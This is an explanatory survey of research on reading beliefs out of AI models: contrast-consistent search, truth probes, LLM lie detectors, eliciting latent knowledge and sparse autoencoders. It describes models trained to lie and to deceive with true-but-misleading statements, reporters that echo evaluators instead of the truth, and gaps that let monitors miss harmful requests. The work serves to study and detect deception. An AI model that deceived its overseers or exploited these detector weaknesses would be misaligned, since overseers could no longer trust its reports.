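Researchers asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. On ordinary prompts, CCS identified the sentiment well. So did two standard methods that ignore negation: principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The accuracy of all three methods on sentiment fell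 to 50%, which is chance. Principal component analysis and k-means now separated the prompts by the added word. The results of CCS varied with its random starting point, and in many of the 50 runs it identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

Real data rarely contain such an arbitrary marker, but they often contain opinions. In the next experiment, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included a randomly chosen opinion from her on each review. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the sentiment. A subtler version never stated her opinion of the text being classified. In the examples, Alice classified texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes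 did well on other topics, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. The other two methods mostly gave the right answer on texts about companies.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that, when the prompt states Alice's opinion, the probe may be detecting only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one she used. These results therefore do not show that CCS found her beliefs. Whether it detected her beliefs or only matching words, the probe missed what the model knew about the review.

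A further experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around popular misconceptions. Adding an instruction to interpret the questions literally made the probes more accurate. The researchers measured this against the correct answers, but someone using CCS as intended would have no labels, so they couldn't tell which wording worked best.

Evidence also suggests that the consistency term contributes little. Principal component analysis scored 70.1% in the original study, only about a point below CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agree more than their accuracies would predict. The contrast pairs probably account for most of the accuracy, since the two texts in a pair differ in little besides their last word and their truth. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*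 (2024) describes the remaining assumption, which is that the next most prominent difference is knowledge, though it could be something else.

Collin Burns suggested that only a few features in a network would resemble truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs will be roughly consistent, so adding more rules of logic to the loss would not exclude them. Something similar causes the human simulator problem, in which a model trained to report another model's knowledge instead learns to report what a person would think.

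### Probes that fail on the word "not"

Training a probe with truth labels keeps it from tracking irrelevant words such as "banana" and "shed" instead of truth, and probes trained this way did well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that such probes can fail on very simple new inputs. Using Meta's language model LLaMA 30b, they rebuilt a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which trains small neural networks to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The training statements covered topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and almost none contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

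| Topic | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover three layers of the model. The further training included the ordinary versions of the test statements, as well as negated statements from the other topic. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have classified roughly 18% of the negated facts correctly, since negation would have made nearly all of its correct answers wrong. The actual scores lie between that figure and chance, so the probes had learned something more complex than a rule that ignores "not", but they had not learned to detect truth.

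CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs made of these statements and their negations. Its loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but its accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the probe had learned to detect negation, giving ordinary statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true. Subtracting each group's average activation should have prevented this, and Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better adjustment might do so.

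"Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" argues that better data probably would not solve this problem. People can only label statements whose truth is clear and uncontroversial, and many other properties coincide with truth on such statements. A probe might be detecting "true and commonly believed", "accepted by the scientific community" or "true and easy to check online". Requiring consistent probabilities does not rule out these properties either, because for any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P and the probability that it is false or lacks P always add up to 1.

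Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not measure the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to a person who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what an always-wrong uncle says. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what he believes or would act on when buying shares. Similarly, a probe is trained to be right about the world, whether or not the model uses the information the probe picks up. Under the honesty guarantee, such a probe could make a model's honest mistake look like a lie.

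### Testing a truth direction against four standards

The same two philosophers later proposed criteria for calling a representation belief-like. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* lists accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and treats each as a matter of degree. One candidate for such a representation is a linear truth direction, a single direction in activation space that separates true from false statements. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported such directions in 2023, and they included negated and compound statements in their datasets partly in response to the failures above.

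Accuracy requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. A truth direction meets this standard almost automatically, since researchers choose it for separating true from false. The restriction to questions the model ought to know matters, for example, in the invented four-cluster network, where v is right about popular misconceptions and u is wrong. If we required accuracy on all questions, we would choose v and conclude that the network was lying. But we can't be confident that the network knows better than to believe a popular misconception, so the standard doesn't apply there. It also doesn't help with disputed claims, such as whether people have free will.

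Coherence requires a probe's outputs to be consistent with both logic and the meaning of statements. If a probe indicates that the model believes the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also indicate that the model believes the dog is to the left of the cup. It should work on "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" as well as on each half. Earlier probes' failures under negation were serious failures of coherence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) extends the test to context by putting affirmed or negated premises before a statement and checking whether the probe's outputs for the statement are coherent. The paper argues that a probe with incoherent outputs has failed to reveal belief.

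Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, so that an auditor who has tested a probe on cities can trust it on medicine. The truth direction does worst on this requirement. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction can differ even between positive and negated statements about cities, and one of their hypotheses was that models represent the truth of different kinds of statement without any unified truth feature. The truth of compound statements was also easier to decode in later layers. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. A model could track truth in a piecemeal way and still have beliefs in some sense, but we could not use a probe to learn what the model believes about anything new. A decoding method could still meet the requirement if researchers could predict which layer and direction to read for each kind of statement.

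The last standard is that the model use the representation as a belief. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true, changed the activations along the truth direction, and measured how this affected the probability of answering "True" or "False". A systematic effect is evidence that the model uses the representation, but only for the task of labelling statements true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a broader test in which a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and it recommends a newspaper instead.

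How a belief affects a model's behavior depends on the model's goals. An honest model uses true beliefs to inform people and a deceptive one uses them to mislead, so the same edit to a belief should affect their answers differently. To predict the effect, researchers have to assume something about the model's goals, but in a test for lying those goals are in doubt.

### Representing a proposition and believing it

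The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) describes a broader programme for this research in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguishes a proposition, such as that it is raining, from the attitudes a system can take towards it. A person can believe that it is raining, want it to rain, give rain a probability of 0.5, or merely suppose that it is raining to work out whether a match would be cancelled. These attitudes to the same proposition have very different effects on what the person does.

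Finding the concepts active in a model doesn't establish which proposition it represents, since "kill" and "humans" occur in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Even the whole proposition doesn't establish whether the model believes it. A model that represents a demographic group being denied loans may believe that this often happens, or may have it as a goal. Supposition is a particular problem for the honesty guarantee. A model that works through a hypothetical case or writes a story may represent a proposition as true within it, and training a probe on plain factual statements doesn't require the probe to distinguish this from belief.

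Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, a system that records an AI system's important attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log could be endless, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. One solution is to log only occurrent attitudes, those active at the time. In a network, these would be in the activations, while standing beliefs would be in the weights. Burns and colleagues note that their truth-probing method requires a model to be actively evaluating whether the input is true. A model that is not doing so may have a standing belief that the probe cannot detect.

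Chalmers uses theories of content to get from computational facts to attitudes. Like Harding, he emphasises information (what causes a state) and use (what the state goes on to cause). Probes rely mainly on information, while causal tracing relies almost entirely on use. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer continues "is in" with "Paris", then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Altering the layer they find can make the model place the tower in Rome and recommend flying there to see it. But the edited model does not name the Eiffel Tower when asked about a tower in Rome, so the new "belief" works in only one direction.

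According to Chalmers, most philosophers think neither idea is sufficient alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open. He admits that no complete theory of content exists, and expects thought logging to take decades. Probes currently cover a small part of thought logging. They need someone to know the true answers during training, they usually test one proposition at a time, and it is unclear how to extend them to goals. Jiahai Feng and colleagues have made some progress on testing more propositions. They use separate probes for names and countries, and another to detect which name goes with which country, so they can read off that Greg lives in Italy without training a probe for that fact.

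Some people deny that AI systems have beliefs. Chalmers proposes avoiding this dispute by studying generalised attitudes that do not require a mind, such as a thermostat's representation of the current temperature and its target temperature. Auditors could restate the honesty guarantee in these terms, but they would still have to say which of a model's states count as its generalised beliefs.

### What lie detectors detect

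In philosophy, lying usually means asserting something false that one doesn't believe, and deceiving means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Williams and colleagues use these definitions to separate cases that a lie detector could confuse. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes can all involve false statements that aren't lies, and a footballer's feint deceives without a statement. A probe for lying therefore has to detect belief, while a probe for deception has to detect intention. Recent tests of lie detectors differ in whether their labels track belief or intention.

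*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains a separate probe for each of four open-weight models, using transcripts from the Liars' Bench dataset. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. This definition improves on labels for truth alone because it excludes errors made from ignorance. But it takes the model's usual answer as evidence of its belief, so it can't identify a model that lies consistently about something. It also infers intent from the instructions, so a probe might learn to detect those instead of the lie. To check for this, the study also scores its probes on kinds of lie that were not in their training data.

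Role play creates a different difficulty for probes. If a user asks a model to play a conspiracy theorist, it may say that the moon landings were faked. The statement is false, and the model may well represent it as false, but the character believes it and the user has not been misled. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses that three language models had written while playing characters with beliefs contrary to fact, and had people review them. They then tested whether eight existing probes flagged the falsehoods or followed the character's beliefs. Many of the probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting role play. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that probes' training data need to separate truth from the things that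 usually accompany it.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss deception that involves no false statements. If someone asks whether a used car has had any faults, "It passed its inspection last month" may be true and still mislead them. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open-source models and found that some reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. A guarantee that a model never asserts what it believes to be false would permit these statements, so a developer who wants to exclude them needs a map from internal states to the intention to mislead.

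*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), the broadest of these comparisons, tries to ensure that the models believe the opposite of what they say. It evaluates two activation probes, a classifier based on the probabilities that a model gives to words, and a judge that reads the reasoning the model writes before answering (its chain of thought). When prompts induced the lies, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

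Cooney then trained 13 reasoning models to lie, and used their chains of thought and new tasks to check what they actually believed. Activation probes and the probability-based classifier both did much worse on these models. The probes' success with prompted lies therefore doesn't show that they found a general representation of disbelief. They may have relied partly on how a model processes a request to lie, and there is no such request when training has made lying the model's normal behaviour. A developer worried about a deceptive model would be worried about lying that comes from training rather than from a prompt.

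Only the judge still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it passes. A score of 0.82 could mean catching 82% of lies and wrongly flagging 18% of honest statements, or catching 70% and wrongly flagging 6%. Among 10,000 statements that include 100 lies, the first detector would flag 82 lies and 1,782 honest statements, and the second would flag 70 lies and 594 honest statements. Either detector could help an investigator decide what to read, but is not accurate enough to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it does not lie.

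The judge's score also partly reflects how Cooney selected the models. The checks a model had to pass to enter the test looked for hidden beliefs in its chain of thought, so they favoured models whose beliefs could be found by reading it.

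## Training a reporter to translate what a model knows

A probe usually answers one kind of question, and training it with labels requires someone to know the right answers. A more ambitious plan is to train a second network, called a reporter, to read a model's activations and answer any question about what the model knows. The reporter would serve as a learned grounding map. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a reporter that answers honestly even when nobody can check its answers. The Alignment Research Center published their report, and researchers call the problem ELK, after the initials of the report's title.

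### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with sensors and actuators too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's main component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. The system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

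Some sequences lead to a good video even though the diamond is gone. For instance, a robber might cover the camera with a screen that shows the diamond on its pedestal. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to infer that something will happen to the camera, so its activations should contain information about the tampering that the video doesn't show.

The reporter is an extra output stage that shares the predictor's internal computation. Developers would train it on scenes simple enough for people to know what happened, such as those where a weak AI system operates the vault. They would then ask it about scenes that people cannot judge.

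To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". A reporter called the direct translator works out the human's variables from the predictor's. Here, it searches the points for the diamond and reports which of the human's values matches that location. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, uses only the footage, the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

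| What happens | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator | Can people check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A robber takes it behind a convincing fake video | No | Yes | No |

Both reporters get every checkable question right, so they have the same training loss. Mistakes in the labels would favour the simulator. If a fake video fooled the labellers in 5 of 100 training scenes, the simulator would match all 100 labels and the translator only 95.

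One response is to collect labels for harder scenes, in which a person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels what really happened. If the camera has 100 software flaws and the operator exploits one the observer hasn't considered, the operator's label will be right where the observer's would be wrong. Such labels rule out a reporter that simulates the observer, but not one that simulates a more thorough person who checks all 100 flaws.

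AI assistants could help people understand still harder scenes. But training assistants that can explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did. The vault's AI system could then exploit some fact about transistors that people still don't know. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* suggests that better data alone probably won't solve the problem, and the training loss probably has to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

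### Penalties meant to favour the translator

If two reporters fit the data equally well, developers could add a rule for choosing between them, such as a penalty on complexity. The predictor already represents what is happening, so a reporter that reads off the answer might be simple, whereas a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. In the diamond example, the translator only has to search a list of points.

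The counterexample is a predictor whose concepts are very different from ours. Fully specifying the translation could then take a very long program, while the human's model of the world is much simpler than the predictor's. If the translation took a million lines of code and human reasoning took a hundred thousand, the rule would choose the simulator. Penalising computation time fails in a similar way, because each human concept might depend on a large share of the predictor's variables. The problem could get worse as predictors improve, because their models of the world would grow while the human model that a simulator needs might stay about the same size.

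The other rule penalises a reporter for depending on the human's view of events. A simulator needs the predicted video, which shows what a person would see, whereas a translator needs the earlier inferences about the room from which the predictor derives the video. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for using "downstream" activations, those closer to the predicted video.

This rule fails if the predictor computes what a person will believe before it computes what is true. Suppose its early activations encode that a screen will hide the room, but not whether the robber will get through the lock. Because of the screen, viewers will think the diamond is safe whether or not the robber gets in. A reporter could give the viewers' answer by reading only the early activations, while an honest reporter would have to use later ones and receive a larger penalty.

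In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for proposals that would survive its existing counterexamples. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. Several entries limited how many of the predictor's activations a reporter could use. These proposals faced much the same difficulty, because predicting a person's belief sometimes takes fewer activations than finding out the truth.

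Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. In a series of ten thefts, a robber might raise the screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the tenth time it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator reports the first nine thefts but says the diamond is safe after the tenth. A direct translator gives almost the same answer for the ninth and tenth, so the penalty should favour it. But the penalty relies on similar activations representing similar situations. If the predictor stores its conclusions as something like sentences, adding "not" might barely change the activations while reversing their meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

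All these counterexamples are hypothetical. The Alignment Research Center looks for methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects a method once it can describe a coherent situation in which the method fails. It says such situations may or may not arise in practice. The counterexamples are good reasons not to base a guarantee on any of these rules, but we can't infer from them how often ordinary training would produce an honest reporter.

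### What the impossibility theorem proves

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs with three kinds of node: facts about the environment, decisions, and the utility that training rewards. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent knows the fact when it decides.

In their main example, an AI system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, along with a question about the weather, and gives an answer, D. Sunshine, Y, affects these measurements, so the diagram has arrows from Y to each of them. The developers have no record of sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to the training reward.

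Changes in the environment are interventions on the diagram. A switch to hotter countries, for example, raises the average temperature from 10°C to 20°C. The paper treats an agent as a function that returns a way of behaving for every possible change. An agent is robustly capable if its behaviour earns the highest possible expected reward under every change. Suppose a wind gauge jams and always reads "no wind", while the reward depends on readings from another station. A robustly capable agent would stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

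To separate honesty from truthfulness, Friedl and colleagues use one diagram, M*, for the actual environment and another, Mᴬ, for the agent's beliefs about it. An answer is truthful if it matches the actual value of Y. The answer y is honest if no other value ŷ is more probable on the agent's own model, given what it has observed:

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations), with both probabilities taken from Mᴬ.

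A football referee who relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate can be honest about every offside call and still get one in a hundred wrong. The definition starts from a given Mᴬ and includes no method for finding it in a network's activations.

The paper first shows that if an agent is capable enough and its observations are enough to determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so rewarding true answers would reward honesty. But in practice, developers can reward only what an evaluator takes to be true. Friedl and colleagues add a node for the evaluator's verdict and call an agent that predicts this verdict an evaluation simulator. This generalises the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

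They then prove two theorems, under different assumptions about the evaluator:

- If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This theorem assumes that the training method is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in the training conditions.

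The proof of the second theorem compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of matching the evaluator's verdict. The evaluator is always right during training, so the same behaviour is best for both goals. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator therefore performs perfectly in training, and a method that doesn't favour some perfectly performing agents over others may produce it. When the evaluator errs outside training, the agent repeats the error.

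As with Santos-Grueiro's theorem about behavioural tests, the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. It is also weak, since "may produce" gives no probability. The abstract makes a broader claim, that no strategy based on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But the theorem covers only indifferent methods, and gradient descent is not indifferent, since researchers have found that it tends to fit simpler functions first. If the direct translator were reliably simpler than the simulator, the theorem would not apply. The counterexample to the complexity penalty therefore matters more here than the theorem, because it describes a case in which the translator is not simpler.

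The theorem about learnable mistakes seems more relevant to current practice, because it doesn't assume indifference and human evaluators do make predictable mistakes. It unrealistically assumes that agents are perfectly optimal, but it is right about what the training rewards.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to use a model's tendency to match its evaluator. During training, the prompt describes how the evaluator judges answers, and after training it describes a better evaluator. In one experiment, a small language model checks a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. The prompt states the evaluator's "suggestibility", which determines the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer. Suggestibility ranged from 33% to 100% in training and was set to 0% for the test. The model then endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with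 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions, although three of the nine training runs showed little benefit.

The result is promising, but the task is easier than the vault. At suggestibility levels below about 67%, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward than endorsing it, so the model had seen many cases in which a stricter evaluator rewarded the truth and only had to continue the pattern. By contrast, no evaluator in the vault's training data can detect a theft behind a convincing fake video.

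### When the model has no matching concept

Friedl and colleagues assume that M* and Mᴬ contain the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This removes much of the problem of choosing a grounding map. If someone asks about the diamond, the agent is guaranteed to have a variable for it, and it is clear which one. Without that assumption, their definition of honesty may not apply, because Mᴬ might not assign any probability to statements about Y. They acknowledge this and ask what an honest answer would be if the question matched nothing in the agent's model of the world.

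Researchers call this an ontology mismatch, where a model's ontology is the set of things into which it divides the world. Christiano and colleagues encounter it when they consider letting people adopt whichever Bayes net best predicts the videos, since that net might not contain "diamond" or "robber" at all. They hope that people who studied the net would eventually find an obviously correct correspondence between it and their own concepts, but they want a description of how people would recognise that correspondence. The mismatch would be less severe if capable models tended to converge on the same concepts, as some researchers hope.

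Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) studies an earlier version of the problem, in which an agent replaces the ontology its programmers used to write its utility function, which scores possible states of the world. For example, an agent's goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and it would then have no way to score states. De Blanc considers defining goals by the agent's sensory inputs, which would stay the same, but rejects this because the programmers care about the room and not the readings.

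He proposes finding a map φ from new states to old ones and giving each new state the utility of the old state it maps to. When φ gives probabilities over several old states, the new state gets the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities. A computer searches for φ and a map in the other direction that let each ontology, when translated through the other, predict the results of actions and the sensory data as well as possible. The search uses only the structure of the two models, not the names of their states.

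De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at either end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs was:

| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about ½ each |
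| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

So the agent should still go to the right-hand end, as expected. But suppose its goal had been to stand in the third of the four places. The same map would give the fourth place in the new corridor a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is right if the programmers wanted it next to the right-hand end, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left. Both descriptions fit the same place in the old corridor, so the old utility function contains no information about which one they meant.

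De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also relies on the actions and sensory inputs staying the same, which is how the map can distinguish left from right. In the vault example, the video is a similar fixed point because both the predictor and the human can interpret it, but it is also what the human simulator uses.

### Assuming a linear translation

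Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, approach the mismatch from the human side by trying to infer what people value from feedback that may rest on false beliefs. In a 2017 experiment, people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. If we knew they believed the hand had grasped the ball, we could conclude that they value grasping the ball, not placing the hand in front of it.

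The model describes a sequence of events by a list of feature strengths, λ, such as how fully the ball was grasped. A person assigns each feature a value, listed in R. The true worth of the events, ⟨λ, R⟩, is the sum of the products of each feature's strength and value. The person sees only an observation, o, and forms a belief ε(o) about the feature strengths, so their feedback is ⟨ε(o), R⟩.

If we know ε and the feedback, we can try to solve for R. Suppose the two features are "ball grasped" and "ball undamaged", and in every observation people believe that both are fully present or both are absent. If they give a score of 5 when both are present, R could be (5, 0), (3, 2) or many other pairs. These pairs give different scores to a robot that grasps the ball but damages it. If people also scored one observation in which they believed only the first feature was present, we could work out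 both values.

Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity about the worth of events disappears if weighted sums of people's beliefs across all observations can reproduce the feature combinations that can occur. In the example, the ambiguity would also be harmless if the two features always occurred together in reality.

Nobody has a list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré also consider substitutes. A model with different features can represent the same values and feedback if a linear map translates its features into the human ones and agrees with people's beliefs about what they observe. If no ambiguity remains in the substitute, it can replace the true model when inferring what people value. They suggest building a substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model, partly because researchers have found linear maps from such representations to features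 that people can interpret.

Unusually, this method lets developers benefit from a translation without writing it down, provided that one exists. However, it removes ambiguity about what people value, not about which of a network's states correspond to which concepts. Guaranteeing that the network has no hidden belief that the diamond is gone would still require the translation itself. The work is theoretical, and the proposal for using real AI models is preliminary. It also depends on a linear translation existing, which researchers have not established for human concepts in general.

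### Language models that explain activations

Researchers have also built reporters for real language models. In LatentQA, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the reporter is a language model that receives activations copied from a target model and learns to answer questions about them in ordinary language. The training answers come from instructions that the researchers wrote. For example, they might tell the target model to talk like a pirate, record its activations, and train the reporter to say that the model will talk like a pirate.

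Adam Karvonen and colleagues extended this approach in 2025 with activation oracles, which Friedl and colleagues cite as a way to predict a language model's beliefs. These explainers also learn from other tasks, such as classifying text and predicting the words near the recorded activations. To test them, the researchers trained target models to have information or tendencies that did not appear in the text the models were reading. When asked, the explainers could often recover this information or these tendencies.

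The explainer can answer correctly without translating what the target model knows, because it is a language model with knowledge of its own. If it can tell from the activations that the text is about the Eiffel Tower, it can say "Paris" whether or not the target model represents the city. In 2025, Millicent Li and colleagues found that such methods could succeed on existing benchmarks without any access to the target model's internals, and that the descriptions often reflected the explainer's knowledge instead of the target's.

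Planted information is a better test, since the explainer cannot get it from the text or from general knowledge. For example, researchers could train the target to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and see whether the explainer says "Rome" or "Paris". They should also compare its answers with those of an explainer that receives only the text. These checks can show that the explainer's answers draw on the activations. But people can check every answer in these tests, because the researchers know what they planted. An explainer could pass them all and still, when asked about a theft that nobody can see, give the answer a human evaluator would give.

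## Finding features first and naming them afterwards

Researchers using probes and interchange interventions start from a human concept and look for the activations that represent it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with reverse engineering, in which researchers split a network into parts, describe what each part does, and then test the descriptions. This order could reveal concepts that nobody would have thought to look for. For example, researchers trained a small network to add numbers as hours add on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network used a Fourier transform, which turns numbers into waves, rather than adding and carrying as people might, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

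Individual neurons are the most obvious parts of a network, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing each feature as a direction in activation space, with only a few features active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network designed to recover those directions.

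### Training a sparse autoencoder

The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero and none is negative. Each entry is the strength of one feature. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each entry by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, ĥ. In the standard version, training minimises this loss:

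L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest entries of z. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. These autoencoders turned 2,304 activations into 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time.

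Nothing in the loss refers to a concept. Researchers hope that the directions that reconstruct the activations with the lowest penalty will be the ones the network uses, but they can differ. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and always occur together, each with strength 1. Representing them separately gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions.

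### Naming features and scoring the names

A trained autoencoder's features are identified only by number. To name one, researchers collect passages that activate it strongly and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. They then test the description on new passages. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested each description by asking a language model to use it to tell apart 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, with a quarter of the descriptions below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. The description of a feature that responds to percent symbols after numbers scored 0.95.

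This procedure produces a grounding map in two steps. The autoencoder picks out the states, and the language model then assigns words to them. The vocabulary is open-ended, but the language model can only use words and phrases it already has.

A high score shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, which isn't enough for a guarantee. A feature named "deception" might respond to any text about deception, including a detective story or a news report on fraud, whether or not the model is deceiving anyone. The score also doesn't measure how the feature affects the model's output. Testing that requires an intervention, as with the board in Othello-GPT.

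### Features that split and features that miss obvious cases

Researchers choose the number of features, and this choice affects which concepts they find. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work in which a feature in a small autoencoder split into several more specific ones in a larger autoencoder. Splitting would be harmless if it stopped once the features were as specific as the network's own, but there is evidence that it does not stop at a natural unit. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a first. The second autoencoder broke a feature for Einstein into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An auditor could reasonably use either level of description.

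A more serious problem for monitoring is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in cases where it plainly applies. Paulo and Belrose cite the example of an autoencoder with one feature for words that start with the letter L and another for the word "lion". The first feature may stay inactive on "lion". The sparsity penalty can encourage this because, if the "lion" direction also includes the information that the word starts with L, that feature alone can represent both facts, and the penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ as before.

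The general feature would still look reliable in most tests, because it responds to "lamp", "letter" and so on. A feature for harmful requests that behaved the same way might respond to most of them but not to requests about one particular poison, because a more specific feature had absorbed that case. A monitor that read only the general feature would miss those requests. More training data doesn't seem to fix this. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data a hundredfold and found that absorption did not fall systematically as the amount increased.

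### Different seeds, different features

If a network had one true set of features, and autoencoders could find it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a different feature in the other so as to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

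Two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M with different seeds, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared features were easy to interpret. One had the description "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865, while its nearest match in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words. An auditor who listed the features of one autoencoder would therefore miss some interpretable features that another run would find.

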